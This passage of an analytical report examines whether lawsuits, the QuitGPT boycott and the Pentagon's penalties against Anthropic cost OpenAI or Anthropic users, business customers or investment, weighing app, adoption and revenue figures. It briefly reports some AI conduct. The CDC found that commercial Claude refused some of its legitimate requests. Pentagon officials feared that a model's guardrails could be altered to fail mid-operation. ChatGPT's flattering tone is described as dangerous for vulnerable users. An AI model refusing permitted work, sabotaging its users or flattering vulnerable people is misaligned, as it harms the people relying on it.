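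The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's monthly users rose only 5% or 6% between August and November, to about 810 million, while Gemini's rose about 30%, to 346 million. Its monthly figure for ChatGPT is lower than OpenAI's weekly one, so either Sensor Tower missed some people or OpenAI counted generously. Even if Sensor Tower had the trend right, Google's release of Gemini 3 in November would explain a shift to Gemini better than a lawsuit filed in August.

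News of the suits was probably most prominent in the United States, so any reaction should have been strongest there. In polling for Epoch AI, the share of American voters who used AI tools at least once or twice a week did not fall. It was 37.0% from mid-July through August and 38.9% in November. The question covered all AI tools, so it would not show whether people switched from ChatGPT to Gemini.

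All these measures are too coarse to detect a small loss. Parents of teenagers had the most obvious reason to act on the Raine case. If a million of them had deleted ChatGPT and kept it off their children's phones, OpenAI would have lost about one user in 800, and Altman could still have made the same announcement.

The figures for phone apps are the strongest evidence that careless rivals gained market share. Fortune (2026) reported estimates by the analytics firm Apptopia that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. Gemini's share rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, and Grok's from 1.6% to 15.2%. Grok's developer, xAI, which the Future of Life Institute graded D that winter, therefore gained more share than Google did.

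But ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled over roughly the same year, so many of Grok's users were probably new to chatbots or used several. The Apptopia comparison also begins seven months before the Raine suit and doesn't show when in the year Grok gained.

### Two dips in business adoption

Ramp's monthly adoption rates, in percent, allow a closer look at timing:

| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic | Any AI | Events at OpenAI |
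|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 33.4 | 9.6 | 41.3 | |
| July | 35.1 | 11.1 | 43.3 | |
| August | about 36.6 | about 12.1 | 44.5 | GPT-5 released; Raine suit |
| September | 35.5 | 12.2 | 43.9 | |
| October | 35.8 | 14.3 | 44.8 | |
| November | 34.8 | 15.1 | 45.0 | Seven more suits |
| December | 36.8 | 16.7 | 46.6 | |
| January 2026 | 35.9 | 19.5 | 46.8 | |

Some of these figures come from adding or subtracting the monthly changes that Ramp reported. The August peak needs the most care because Ramp's reports conflict. Ramp's economist, Kharazian (2025), in *OpenAI growth rebounds following GPT-5 launch*, put OpenAI at 35% in August, up 1.5 points from July, but Kharazian (2025), in *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July*, put July at 35.1%. Adding 1.5 points to that July figure gives a peak of about 36.6%, which makes more sense because Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led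 by Anthropic* (2025) described October's 35.8% as below the August high.

OpenAI's rate fell about 1.1 points in September, the first full month after the Raine suit, and another point in November, when the seven further suits were filed. This is roughly the pattern to expect if lawsuits drove businesses away. The falls were probably real, because Ramp had more than 30,000 corporate card customers that summer, and with a sample that large, chance alone would move a month's figure by only about half a point.

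Other things can also move OpenAI's rate by a point. GPT-5 brought in new subscribers in August, and some may have tried it for a month and cancelled. Companies were already dropping chatbot subscriptions such as ChatGPT in June, as Kharazian told The Information, two months before the Raines sued. And OpenAI's rate fell 0.9 points in January, when Anthropic gained 2.8 points with the help of what Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) called a viral coding product.

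The share of businesses paying OpenAI can dip without a rise in cancellations. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) found that about 4% of OpenAI's business customers cancelled each month. With 35.8% of businesses paying, cancellations would lower the share by about 1.4 points a month unless OpenAI replaced those customers. If new customers had added only 0.4 points in November, the share would have fallen by a point with cancellations at their usual rate. Anthropic's cancellation rate was nearly identical, and 79% of its customers also paid OpenAI, so most of them had added a supplier without dropping OpenAI.

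Adoption of any AI is a poor control for OpenAI's adoption, because about four in five businesses that paid for AI paid OpenAI, so OpenAI's losses lower the total too. In November the total barely moved while OpenAI's rate fell by a point. That could be because firms switched from OpenAI to Anthropic or Google, or because some firms gave up on AI as others started, so it doesn't show that OpenAI had a problem of its own. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) warned against overreacting to the drop, and a month later OpenAI's rate was above its August peak.

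The recovery rules out a large, lasting loss of business customers but not a small one, because nobody knows how fast OpenAI would have grown without the suits. From June to August its rate rose about 1.6 points a month. At that pace it would have reached 43% by December, more than six points above the actual figure. But GPT-5 was released during those summer months, and Kharazian thought slower growth was natural as competitors established themselves in the market.

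Businesses had less reason than families to react. The suits concern teenagers and vulnerable adults who confided in a chatbot, and a firm that uses ChatGPT to draft contracts might see no connection. But Epoch AI estimated that consumer subscriptions brought in at least 70% of OpenAI's revenue in July 2025. OpenAI's annualized revenue, a recent month's revenue scaled up to a year, rose from $13 billion in August to $19 billion in mid-December. Epoch AI called this growth roughly on track with its earlier trend, which pointed to about $21 billion by the end of the year.

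### The share price held

OpenAI's main funding round of 2025 came too early to show whether the lawsuits affected its fundraising. The company raised $40 billion at a post-money valuation of $300 billion on March 31, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost four weeks before the GPT-4o update.

The campaign against the restructuring threatened this funding, as it had threatened the 2024 round. SoftBank, which led the round, could cut it to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of the year, so blocking the plan could have cost OpenAI up to $20 billion. But SoftBank accepted the compromise that OpenAI announced in May, and had paid in full by the end of December.

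The sale of employees' shares is a better test of the lawsuits' effect, because the Raines sued while it was under way. In early August, investors were discussing a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. The sale closed at that valuation at the beginning of October, five weeks after the suit, with employees selling about $6.6 billion of shares. The buyers had time to ask for a discount and some reason to worry, since the Raines had also listed ten unnamed investors as defendants. There is no sign that the suit lowered the price, though enthusiasm for AI was high that autumn and might have raised it without the suit.

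Staff numbers are of little use here, because Meta was recruiting OpenAI's researchers that summer with enormous pay offers.

### Costs in court and in the product

Lawsuits are the clearest harm to OpenAI from the criticism. By October 2026 it faced dozens of private suits, many of which California's courts had combined into one proceeding. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They cite as evidence warnings from whistleblowers and OpenAI's unkept promise of more computing power for safety research. Complaints that safety staff made in 2024 are therefore now part of a consumer-protection case. It is too soon to know whether these suits will affect sales, because Ramp's latest adoption rate for OpenAI,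 40.6%, is for September, before the eight states sued.

OpenAI's reply resembled the argument about careless rivals. It said it had built protections for young users "that many other AI products lack" and asked for industry-wide rules, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The same article noted that plaintiffs had won $942 million from Meta in similar litigation. That amount would equal about 18 days of OpenAI's revenue at the December 2025 rate. Damages in the private suits could add to it, but none of the money would go to a competitor.

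OpenAI also changed ChatGPT in response to the criticism. It added parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and Altman announced plans to identify users' ages and stop ChatGPT from discussing suicide with teenagers. In August 2026 the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter limits. OpenAI also reported reducing undesirable responses by 65% to 80%, according to Santa Clara University.

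Some of this work may have made ChatGPT less popular. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to a New York Times investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. One goal was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The Decoder reported that OpenAI brought back a warmer tone that month because people missed GPT-4o's friendliness.

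If safety criticism made OpenAI lose users in 2025, the most likely explanation is that people found the new ChatGPT cold and moved to a chatbot that flattered them more, perhaps one from a less careful developer. They may have done so without ever hearing of the Raine case. Turley's message is better evidence for this than any of the adoption figures, because he had internal data on how people used the product. But he also blamed "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", and the number of weekly users kept rising at its earlier pace. OpenAI tried to win back any users it had lost by restoring some of the warmth that critics considered dangerous for vulnerable users.

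## The 2026 ChatGPT boycott over OpenAI's Pentagon contract

Critics of OpenAI organized a boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026, and it grew fastest after Friday, February 27. That day the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude and designated the company a supply chain risk, because Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Late that night Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*, Altman's terms included the same two limits Anthropic had insisted on.

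The next day, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed three uses the company would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract let the department use the models for "all lawful purposes", and it barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. OpenAI argued that other safeguards compensated for this. The models would run only in the cloud, OpenAI would control its own safety filters, and its security-cleared staff would stay involved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), the wording still left room for interpretation.

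On Monday, March 2, Altman wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and that it "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. The same day, OpenAI announced new contract language that bars deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government buys. OpenAI also said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The backlash very probably caused this change, since OpenAI was defending the original text two days earlier.

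### What the boycotters objected to

The boycott campaign, QuitGPT, began before the contract. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose wrongdoing, its organizers said they started it in response to a political donation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a group that supports President Trump. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* put the gift at $25 million. Other supporters finally joined because US Immigration and Customs Enforcement screened résumés with an OpenAI model, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. By mid-February, two weeks before the Pentagon deal, the campaign claimed more than 700,000 supporters, Futurism reported.

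QuitGPT wants OpenAI's executives to stop giving money to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, which is a demand about party politics. It also wants the company to bar anyone from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. Mass surveillance is a harm that a government could do with an AI model that works perfectly. The objection to autonomous weapons is closest to what AI researchers usually mean by safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that current systems aren't reliable enough to run such weapons, and Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, warned that the weapons' mistakes would kill civilians and American troops.

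Some supporters had a wider complaint about safety. In VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman called OpenAI a typical technology company "showing no responsibility". Fortune (2026) reported that others mainly thought Altman was a hypocrite, because he had backed Anthropic's stand before signing his own deal. A count of deleted apps doesn't separate these motives, so OpenAI's total losses from the boycott are an upper limit on its losses from the safety complaints.

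### One weekend in the app stores

The app figures that most news reports used come from Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gave these changes from one day to the next in the United States:

| | Friday, February 27 | Saturday, February 28 | Sunday, March 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | not given | +295% | not given |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | -13% | -5% |
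| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | not given |
| ChatGPT daily users | not given | -13% | -5% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store on Saturday, a month after ranking 124th. On Monday it passed ChatGPT in total US downloads for the first time. ChatGPT received more than 5,000 one-star reviews that day.

Some of these figures are less dramatic than they look. ChatGPT's downloads had jumped on Friday before they fell, and on Sunday they were only about 6% below Thursday's level. Claude's downloads had doubled by Saturday. The 13% fall in ChatGPT's daily users came on a Saturday, when fewer people are at work, and Lee put the fall from the previous week at only 2%. Lee also reported that visits to ChatGPT's website were 17% lower on Sunday than a week earlier, but the comparison date, February 23, was a Monday.

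The 295% increase is even weaker evidence of how many customers OpenAI lost. It means that nearly four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday, but Sensor Tower's post gives neither number. Ekpotu (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, wrote that OpenAI had lost "millions of its loyal customers" in a weekend because of the contract, but didn't say how many uninstalls the percentage was based on. Lee's post allows a check on that claim. Daily uninstalls averaged three times their usual level from February 28 to March 3, so those four days produced about eight normal days' worth of extra uninstalls. If 10,000 Americans delete ChatGPT on a normal day, the backlash added 80,000 uninstalls. Adding two million would require 250,000 uninstalls on a normal day, or about 7.5 million a month.

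### Counting the boycotters

QuitGPT's own count is larger. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) reported it as more than 1.5 million around March 1, and FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported more than 2.5 million a few days later. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so OpenAI would have lost about 0.28% of them even if all 2.5 million had been users who left for good.

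The 2.5 million supporters claimed by the campaign include people who cancelled a subscription, people who pledged to stop using ChatGPT and people who shared news of the boycott. By June the claim had reached four million, and the campaign's website said it was based on petition signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data", according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. This method might count someone three times for signing, sharing a post and deleting the app, and could include people who had never used ChatGPT. In February, when the campaign claimed 700,000 supporters, about 17,000 people had signed its pledge to cancel.

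The boycott's organizers told Psst.org that they had directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations, a figure Psst.org did not verify. Small (2026) reported that ChatGPT had 50 million paying subscribers on the day of the deal, so 200,000 would be about 0.4% of them. At $20 a month, that many subscriptions bring in $48 million a year, or roughly 0.25% of OpenAI's annualized revenue in December 2025. The organizers also claimed to have cut OpenAI's market capitalization by $1.5 billion, which must be their own calculation because OpenAI's shares weren't trading on an exchange.

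### ChatGPT after March

According to Sensor Tower figures reported by TechYes (2026), ChatGPT uninstalls were up 413% in March and 132% in April from the same months of 2025. Part of the April rise, which Futurism called "whopping", came from growth in users. ChatGPT had 78% more monthly users in April than a year earlier, so uninstalls per user were up only about 30%. The same calculation for March gives a rise of between 90% and 190%, depending on how fast the number of users was growing that month, so most of the increase in uninstalls per user had gone by April.

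Even the remaining 30% may have had little to do with the Pentagon. *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time* (Mehta, 2026) reports that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February and that about 17% of daily users were seeing them by May. Anthropic had run Super Bowl commercials mocking the ads.

ChatGPT's total audience kept growing. At the end of March, TechCrunch's *Anthropic's Claude popularity with paying consumers is skyrocketing* (2026) found that OpenAI was still gaining paying subscribers rapidly, using the research firm Indagari's data on card payments by about 28 million American consumers. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in May.

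ChatGPT's market share fell after the boycott began, but it had been falling since long before. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimated that ChatGPT's share of daily users among the main US chatbot apps dropped from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, or 2.5 points a month. Apptopia reported a share of 38.1% in April, a loss of about two points a month since February. If the boycott had driven away many Americans, the decline should have sped up.

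The effect on Claude is much easier to see. Its share on the same measure rose from 1.5% in January to nearly 4% in February and 13.1% in April. Apptopia credited the February rise mostly to better products and advertising, and Indagari's data partly support that. New Claude subscriptions climbed most steeply between late January and February 26, before OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract. Anthropic had released Claude Cowork, a tool for office work, in January, and its coding tool, Claude Code, was already popular. But news of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also broke in late January, so the dispute could also have contributed from the start. Most of the gain in share came after February, and publicity from the dispute probably helped.

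Claude kept many of those users for a while. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported that the number of paying Claude users in Indagari's data was still rising in mid-May and was up about 75% since January. By August, Claude's monthly downloads were 57% below their March high and its daily users were 12.4% below their June peak, according to Apptopia.

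Not everyone who started using Claude stopped using ChatGPT. In May, 65.8% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January. Apptopia concluded from this in June that Claude was "not stealing" ChatGPT's mobile users. That conclusion is too strong, because some of the other third may have quit ChatGPT. A month later Apptopia found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. In the three other pairings it tested, people who tried a second chatbot then spent more time with the first.

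Subscription receipts show more directly who stopped paying. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed about 43,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025:

| Paying for at the end of December | People | Still paying for ChatGPT at the end of June |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT only | 40,857 | 80.4% |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 2,439 | 72.5% |

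Among those who had paid for both, 24.7% now paid only for Claude and 5.0% only for ChatGPT. People who already had an alternative evidently found it easier to drop ChatGPT. But they were so few that if they had left at the same rate as everyone else, ChatGPT would have kept only about 190 more of the 43,000, or 0.4%. People who first subscribed to Claude during the boycott are in the table's first row, where they can't be distinguished from ordinary cancellations. A fifth of the people in that row left within six months, but nobody can tell whether that was unusual without figures for an earlier half-year. If OpenAI lost 200,000 of its 50 million subscribers to the boycott, as the organizers believe, its retention rate would have fallen by less than half a percentage point.

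Most consumers who left ChatGPT planned to switch to Claude. Boycotters posted guides to moving accounts there, and Anthropic released a feature for importing a user's history from other chatbots. Most people who switched saw it as an improvement, but OpenAI and Anthropic both had a C+ in the *AI Safety Index* of winter 2025, the last before the boycott.

Less careful developers gained little that spring. Grok had been growing, but its US daily users fell every month from March to July. Meta's chatbot did gain, and by August it had passed Gemini as the second most used chatbot app in the country. The boycott is an unlikely cause, because the chatbot's share jumped three points in July, four months after the boycott's peak. Blacker (2026) found in *GenAI Chatbots* that people spent less than half as long each day in Meta's chatbot as in ChatGPT.

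### Business customers and the crossover

Anthropic overtook OpenAI among American businesses in the same months. Ramp's adoption rates, in percent, were:

| Month in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 35.9 | 19.5 | 46.8 |
| February | 34.4 or 35.4 | 24.4 | 47.6 |
| March | 35.2 | 30.6 | 50.4 |
| April | 32.3 | 34.4 | 50.6 |

OpenAI's February figure is uncertain because Ramp's reports conflict. *How did Anthropic do it?* reported a fall of 1.5 points from January, which implies 34.4%. A month later, *What drives AI adoption?* put OpenAI 11 points ahead of Anthropic in February, which implies 35.4%.

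Neither version of the figures fits a boycott well. OpenAI announced its contract with one day left in February, so almost all the customers it lost that month had left before the deal. In March, when firms angry about the deal had the most reason to leave, OpenAI's rate rose 0.8 points in one version and fell 0.2 in the other. The large drop, 2.9 points, came in April. Some firms may have decided in March to leave and waited for their contracts to run out. But a firm on a monthly plan that cancelled in the first week of March would usually have shown up in March's figures, because most billing dates come later in the month.

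Anthropic's gains don't show a clear change in trend either. It added 4.9 points in February. Two more months at that pace would have taken it to 34.2% in April, and it reached 34.4%. Sympathy over the Pentagon dispute, which was already in the news, may have added to February's gain, but anger at OpenAI's contract can't have added much, because OpenAI hadn't yet signed it.

Ramp's Ara Kharazian made the best case that the backlash mattered to businesses. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex performed about equally well, Codex was cheaper, and Anthropic was so short of computing power that it had to ration customers' use. Yet among firms buying AI for the first time, Anthropic won about 70% of its contests with OpenAI. Kharazian suggested that Claude had become "cool", noting that the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz had both started using it after the Pentagon deal. Two famous customers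 are weak evidence of why companies chose Anthropic, and the 70% figure is for February, but the preference for the more expensive of two similar products still needs an explanation.

Programmers' habitual use of Claude Code would explain Anthropic's growth among businesses at least as well as moral objections to OpenAI's Pentagon contract. VentureBeat (2026) credited the tool with much of that growth, from under 8% of businesses in April 2025. By March 2026 Anthropic already led OpenAI in software, finance and professional services, the three sectors that use AI most, while OpenAI led in all the others. A popular coding tool would produce roughly that pattern. Moral objections would probably have spread more evenly across sectors, although software firms may employ more people who follow such disputes.

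OpenAI objected to the measure after Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic had overtaken it. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying of the company's large corporate deals that "these are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card". Ramp counts invoices as well as card payments, but only those that pass through its system. Anthropic's lead is probably real, because Okta, which sells software for managing employees' logins, also found in its own index of business AI that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in March.

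OpenAI's adoption rate recovered from its low point to 40.6% by September, higher than in any month before the boycott. Ramp's change of method in June may account for part of the recovery, but OpenAI evidently had little trouble replacing any business customers who left in disgust in March.

### The staff

Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran hardware and operations in OpenAI's robotics division, announced on March 7 that she was leaving over the contract. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported that she called her resignation a matter of "principle". She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got". The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal* also reported her complaint that the company had moved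 too fast. OpenAI pointed out that she was not a researcher and did not lead the whole division.

Kalinowski is the only named employee whose departure press reports tie to the contract. QuitGPT's organizers spoke of "some big employee resignations since our launch" but named no one, and said many people in the industry had told them they might want to leave and join the campaign. Altman took the unease seriously enough to plan a meeting of all employees for March 3, the day QuitGPT's supporters demonstrated outside OpenAI's headquarters. Still, one executive is a small loss compared with the safety departures of 2024. Like Jan Leike, Kalinowski objected to what OpenAI was doing, so better press would not have kept her.

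### The $122 billion round

OpenAI finished the largest private fundraising in history a month after the boycott's peak, but investors had promised most of the money beforehand. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in new investment on February 27, the day of the Pentagon deal. Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, valuing the company at $730 billion before the new money. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that the final total was $122 billion, which valued the company at $852 billion including the new money, and that the financing had been under way for months.

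About 90% of the round therefore provides no evidence of how investors reacted, but the last $12 billion provides a little. On the evening of February 27, before the first spike in uninstalls, The Information reported that OpenAI expected about $10 billion more from financial investors by the end of March, a forecast repeated in The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026). OpenAI raised $12 billion, at an unchanged price. Investors who join a round late usually accept the price set by the first investors, so any loss of confidence would have shown up as a shortfall in the amount raised.

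Amazon could still withhold $35 billion of its investment unless OpenAI went public or reached a technical milestone. A boycott big enough to spoil a public offering could have put that money at risk. By June, OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public, according to press reports.

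## The US government's penalties against Anthropic

Anthropic's fight with the Trump administration in 2026 is a useful comparison, although it was not a case of safety criticism. The administration thought Anthropic restricted its models too much, the opposite of safety critics' usual complaint about labs. It could also order federal agencies and defense contractors to stop using Anthropic, whereas critics can only try to persuade customers to leave. If those orders did Anthropic little harm, open letters seem unlikely to do much.

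That inference has a gap. People who liked Anthropic for its caution had reason to think better of it when the Pentagon attacked it for being cautious, but they would think worse of it if safety researchers showed that the caution was a pretense. So the government could drive away many of Anthropic's contractors and still improve its reputation, while safety critics might harm its reputation without driving away many contractors.

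### Two limits on military use

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, nevertheless gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

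That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted that Claude was reliable enough for such weapons and argued that surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over the military. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it didn't agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, and said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for commandeering essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

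Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, set out its reasons in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails, or the model itself, so that it failed during a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the incident behind his most concrete concern, in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood the exchange.

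The department had some basis for worrying about refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but soldiers in combat can't wait for that kind of fix.

Anthropic replied that it can't see, change or switch off the systems that run the military's version of Claude, and that only the contract enforces the two limits. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) adds that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the department's terms instead of arguing about them in public.

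### What the government barred

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments that depended on it up to six months. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company that did business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have applied to Amazon and Google, which each own at least a tenth of Anthropic and sell cloud services to the military.

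Civilian agencies obeyed within days. The General Services Administration removed Claude from the AI service it runs for other agencies. Agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services cut off access or began doing so.

The formal letters that reached Anthropic on March 4 were much narrower than Hegseth's post. Customers had to give up Claude only in work done directly under contracts with the department, as Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told them the next day. The department had in fact made two designations, under separate laws, and they have fared differently in court:

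| | Older defense purchasing law | 2018 supply chain security law |
|---|---|---|
| The risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the designation barred | Anthropic as a supplier for national security systems | Sales of Claude to the department, and contractors' use of it on the department's contracts |
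| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Struck down, August 27 | Upheld, September 25 |

Within the week, the department's chief information officer gave its offices and contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed challenges in both courts on March 9. On March 26, the California court blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and one designation, so the broadest version of the ban lasted only four weeks. The same court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. The judge found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticizing the government.

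The government's own conduct provided some of the best evidence for that. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Officials later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for sensitive work. The ruling doesn't require the department to buy from Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

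Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one.

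Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers manipulation of a product even when the supplier means well. Anthropic has no remote switch for Claude, but it shapes the model's behavior in training, and the military will need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant the law to cover deceit and subversion, not a supplier openly enforcing the limits in its contract.

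On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

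The courts also disagree about why Anthropic was penalized. The California judge attributed the penalties to its public criticism of the government, and the majority in Washington to its refusal to sign a contract term. Anthropic therefore lost the business because of its caution if the majority is right, or because it spoke publicly about caution if the California judge is right. Neither court attributed the designation to outsiders' complaints that Anthropic was careless.

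### Money lost and money at risk

To win an emergency order, a company usually has to show that it will suffer serious harm that money can't repair later. Anthropic therefore had good reason to stress its losses, and its court filings mix a few actual ones with much larger forecasts:

| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year agreement with the Department of War | Up to $200 million | Cancelled |
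| A partner serving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Not stated; the partner's whole contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year | Switched to a rival's model for that work |
| Inquiries from worried business customers | More than 100 customers | No stated loss |
| Work for the Department of War in 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars | At risk |
| All revenue in 2026 | "Multiple billions of dollars" | At risk |

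The cancelled agreement and the FDA partner's switch are the only specific, named losses. The agreement was worth up to $200 million and had been running for seven months, so the department may already have paid part of that. Even the full amount comes to $100 million a year, about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in February.

Other losses have no dollar figure. Civilian agencies stopped using Claude for at least some weeks. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen". The FDA isn't part of the military, so the FDA partner's switch shows that the campaign against Anthropic also lost the company business outside defense, where the supply chain laws didn't apply.

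The forecasts are much less certain, because little was known about how customers would respond. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, in its March 9 complaint, said "hundreds of millions of dollars" were at near-term risk. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, thought the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, according to a court filing quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. His estimate allowed for how likely each customer was to take a "maximal reading" of those actions. Anthropic's lawyer gave the court a range from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*.

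Four days before Anthropic sued, Amodei had told customers that "the vast majority" of them were unaffected. He and Rao could both have been right, because Amodei was explaining the narrow formal letter and Rao was estimating how customers would react if they believed Hegseth's post. But both had an incentive to slant their accounts, since Amodei needed to keep customers calm and Rao needed to convince a judge that many of them might leave.

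Rao's forecast was never tested, because it assumed the government's actions would stand, and the California court blocked most of them within weeks. The appeals court's September ruling leaves only the narrower exclusion in place. Anthropic estimated in the California case that the full set of penalties would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients tied to the department. Some of that revenue remains at risk. CCIA, the trade association for computer and communications companies, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

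### Revenue tripled in three months

Anthropic's revenue grew faster after the US government penalized it. Its annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to AlgeriaTech, and about $14 billion in February, according to Particle News. By May it was $47 billion. If it had kept growing at the pace of the first weeks of the year, it would have reached between $27 billion and $39 billion by May, depending on the exact dates of the figures.

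Anthropic's growth doesn't prove that the penalties were harmless. Suppose they cost the company $3 billion in revenue between March and December, which would fit Rao's phrase. That is $300 million a month, and Anthropic was taking in about $3.9 billion a month by May. Its revenue would have been about 7% lower than without the penalties, a gap too small to notice from its growth.

Anthropic's shortage of computing power that spring would also have reduced any loss, because another customer could use the capacity a departing contractor gave up.

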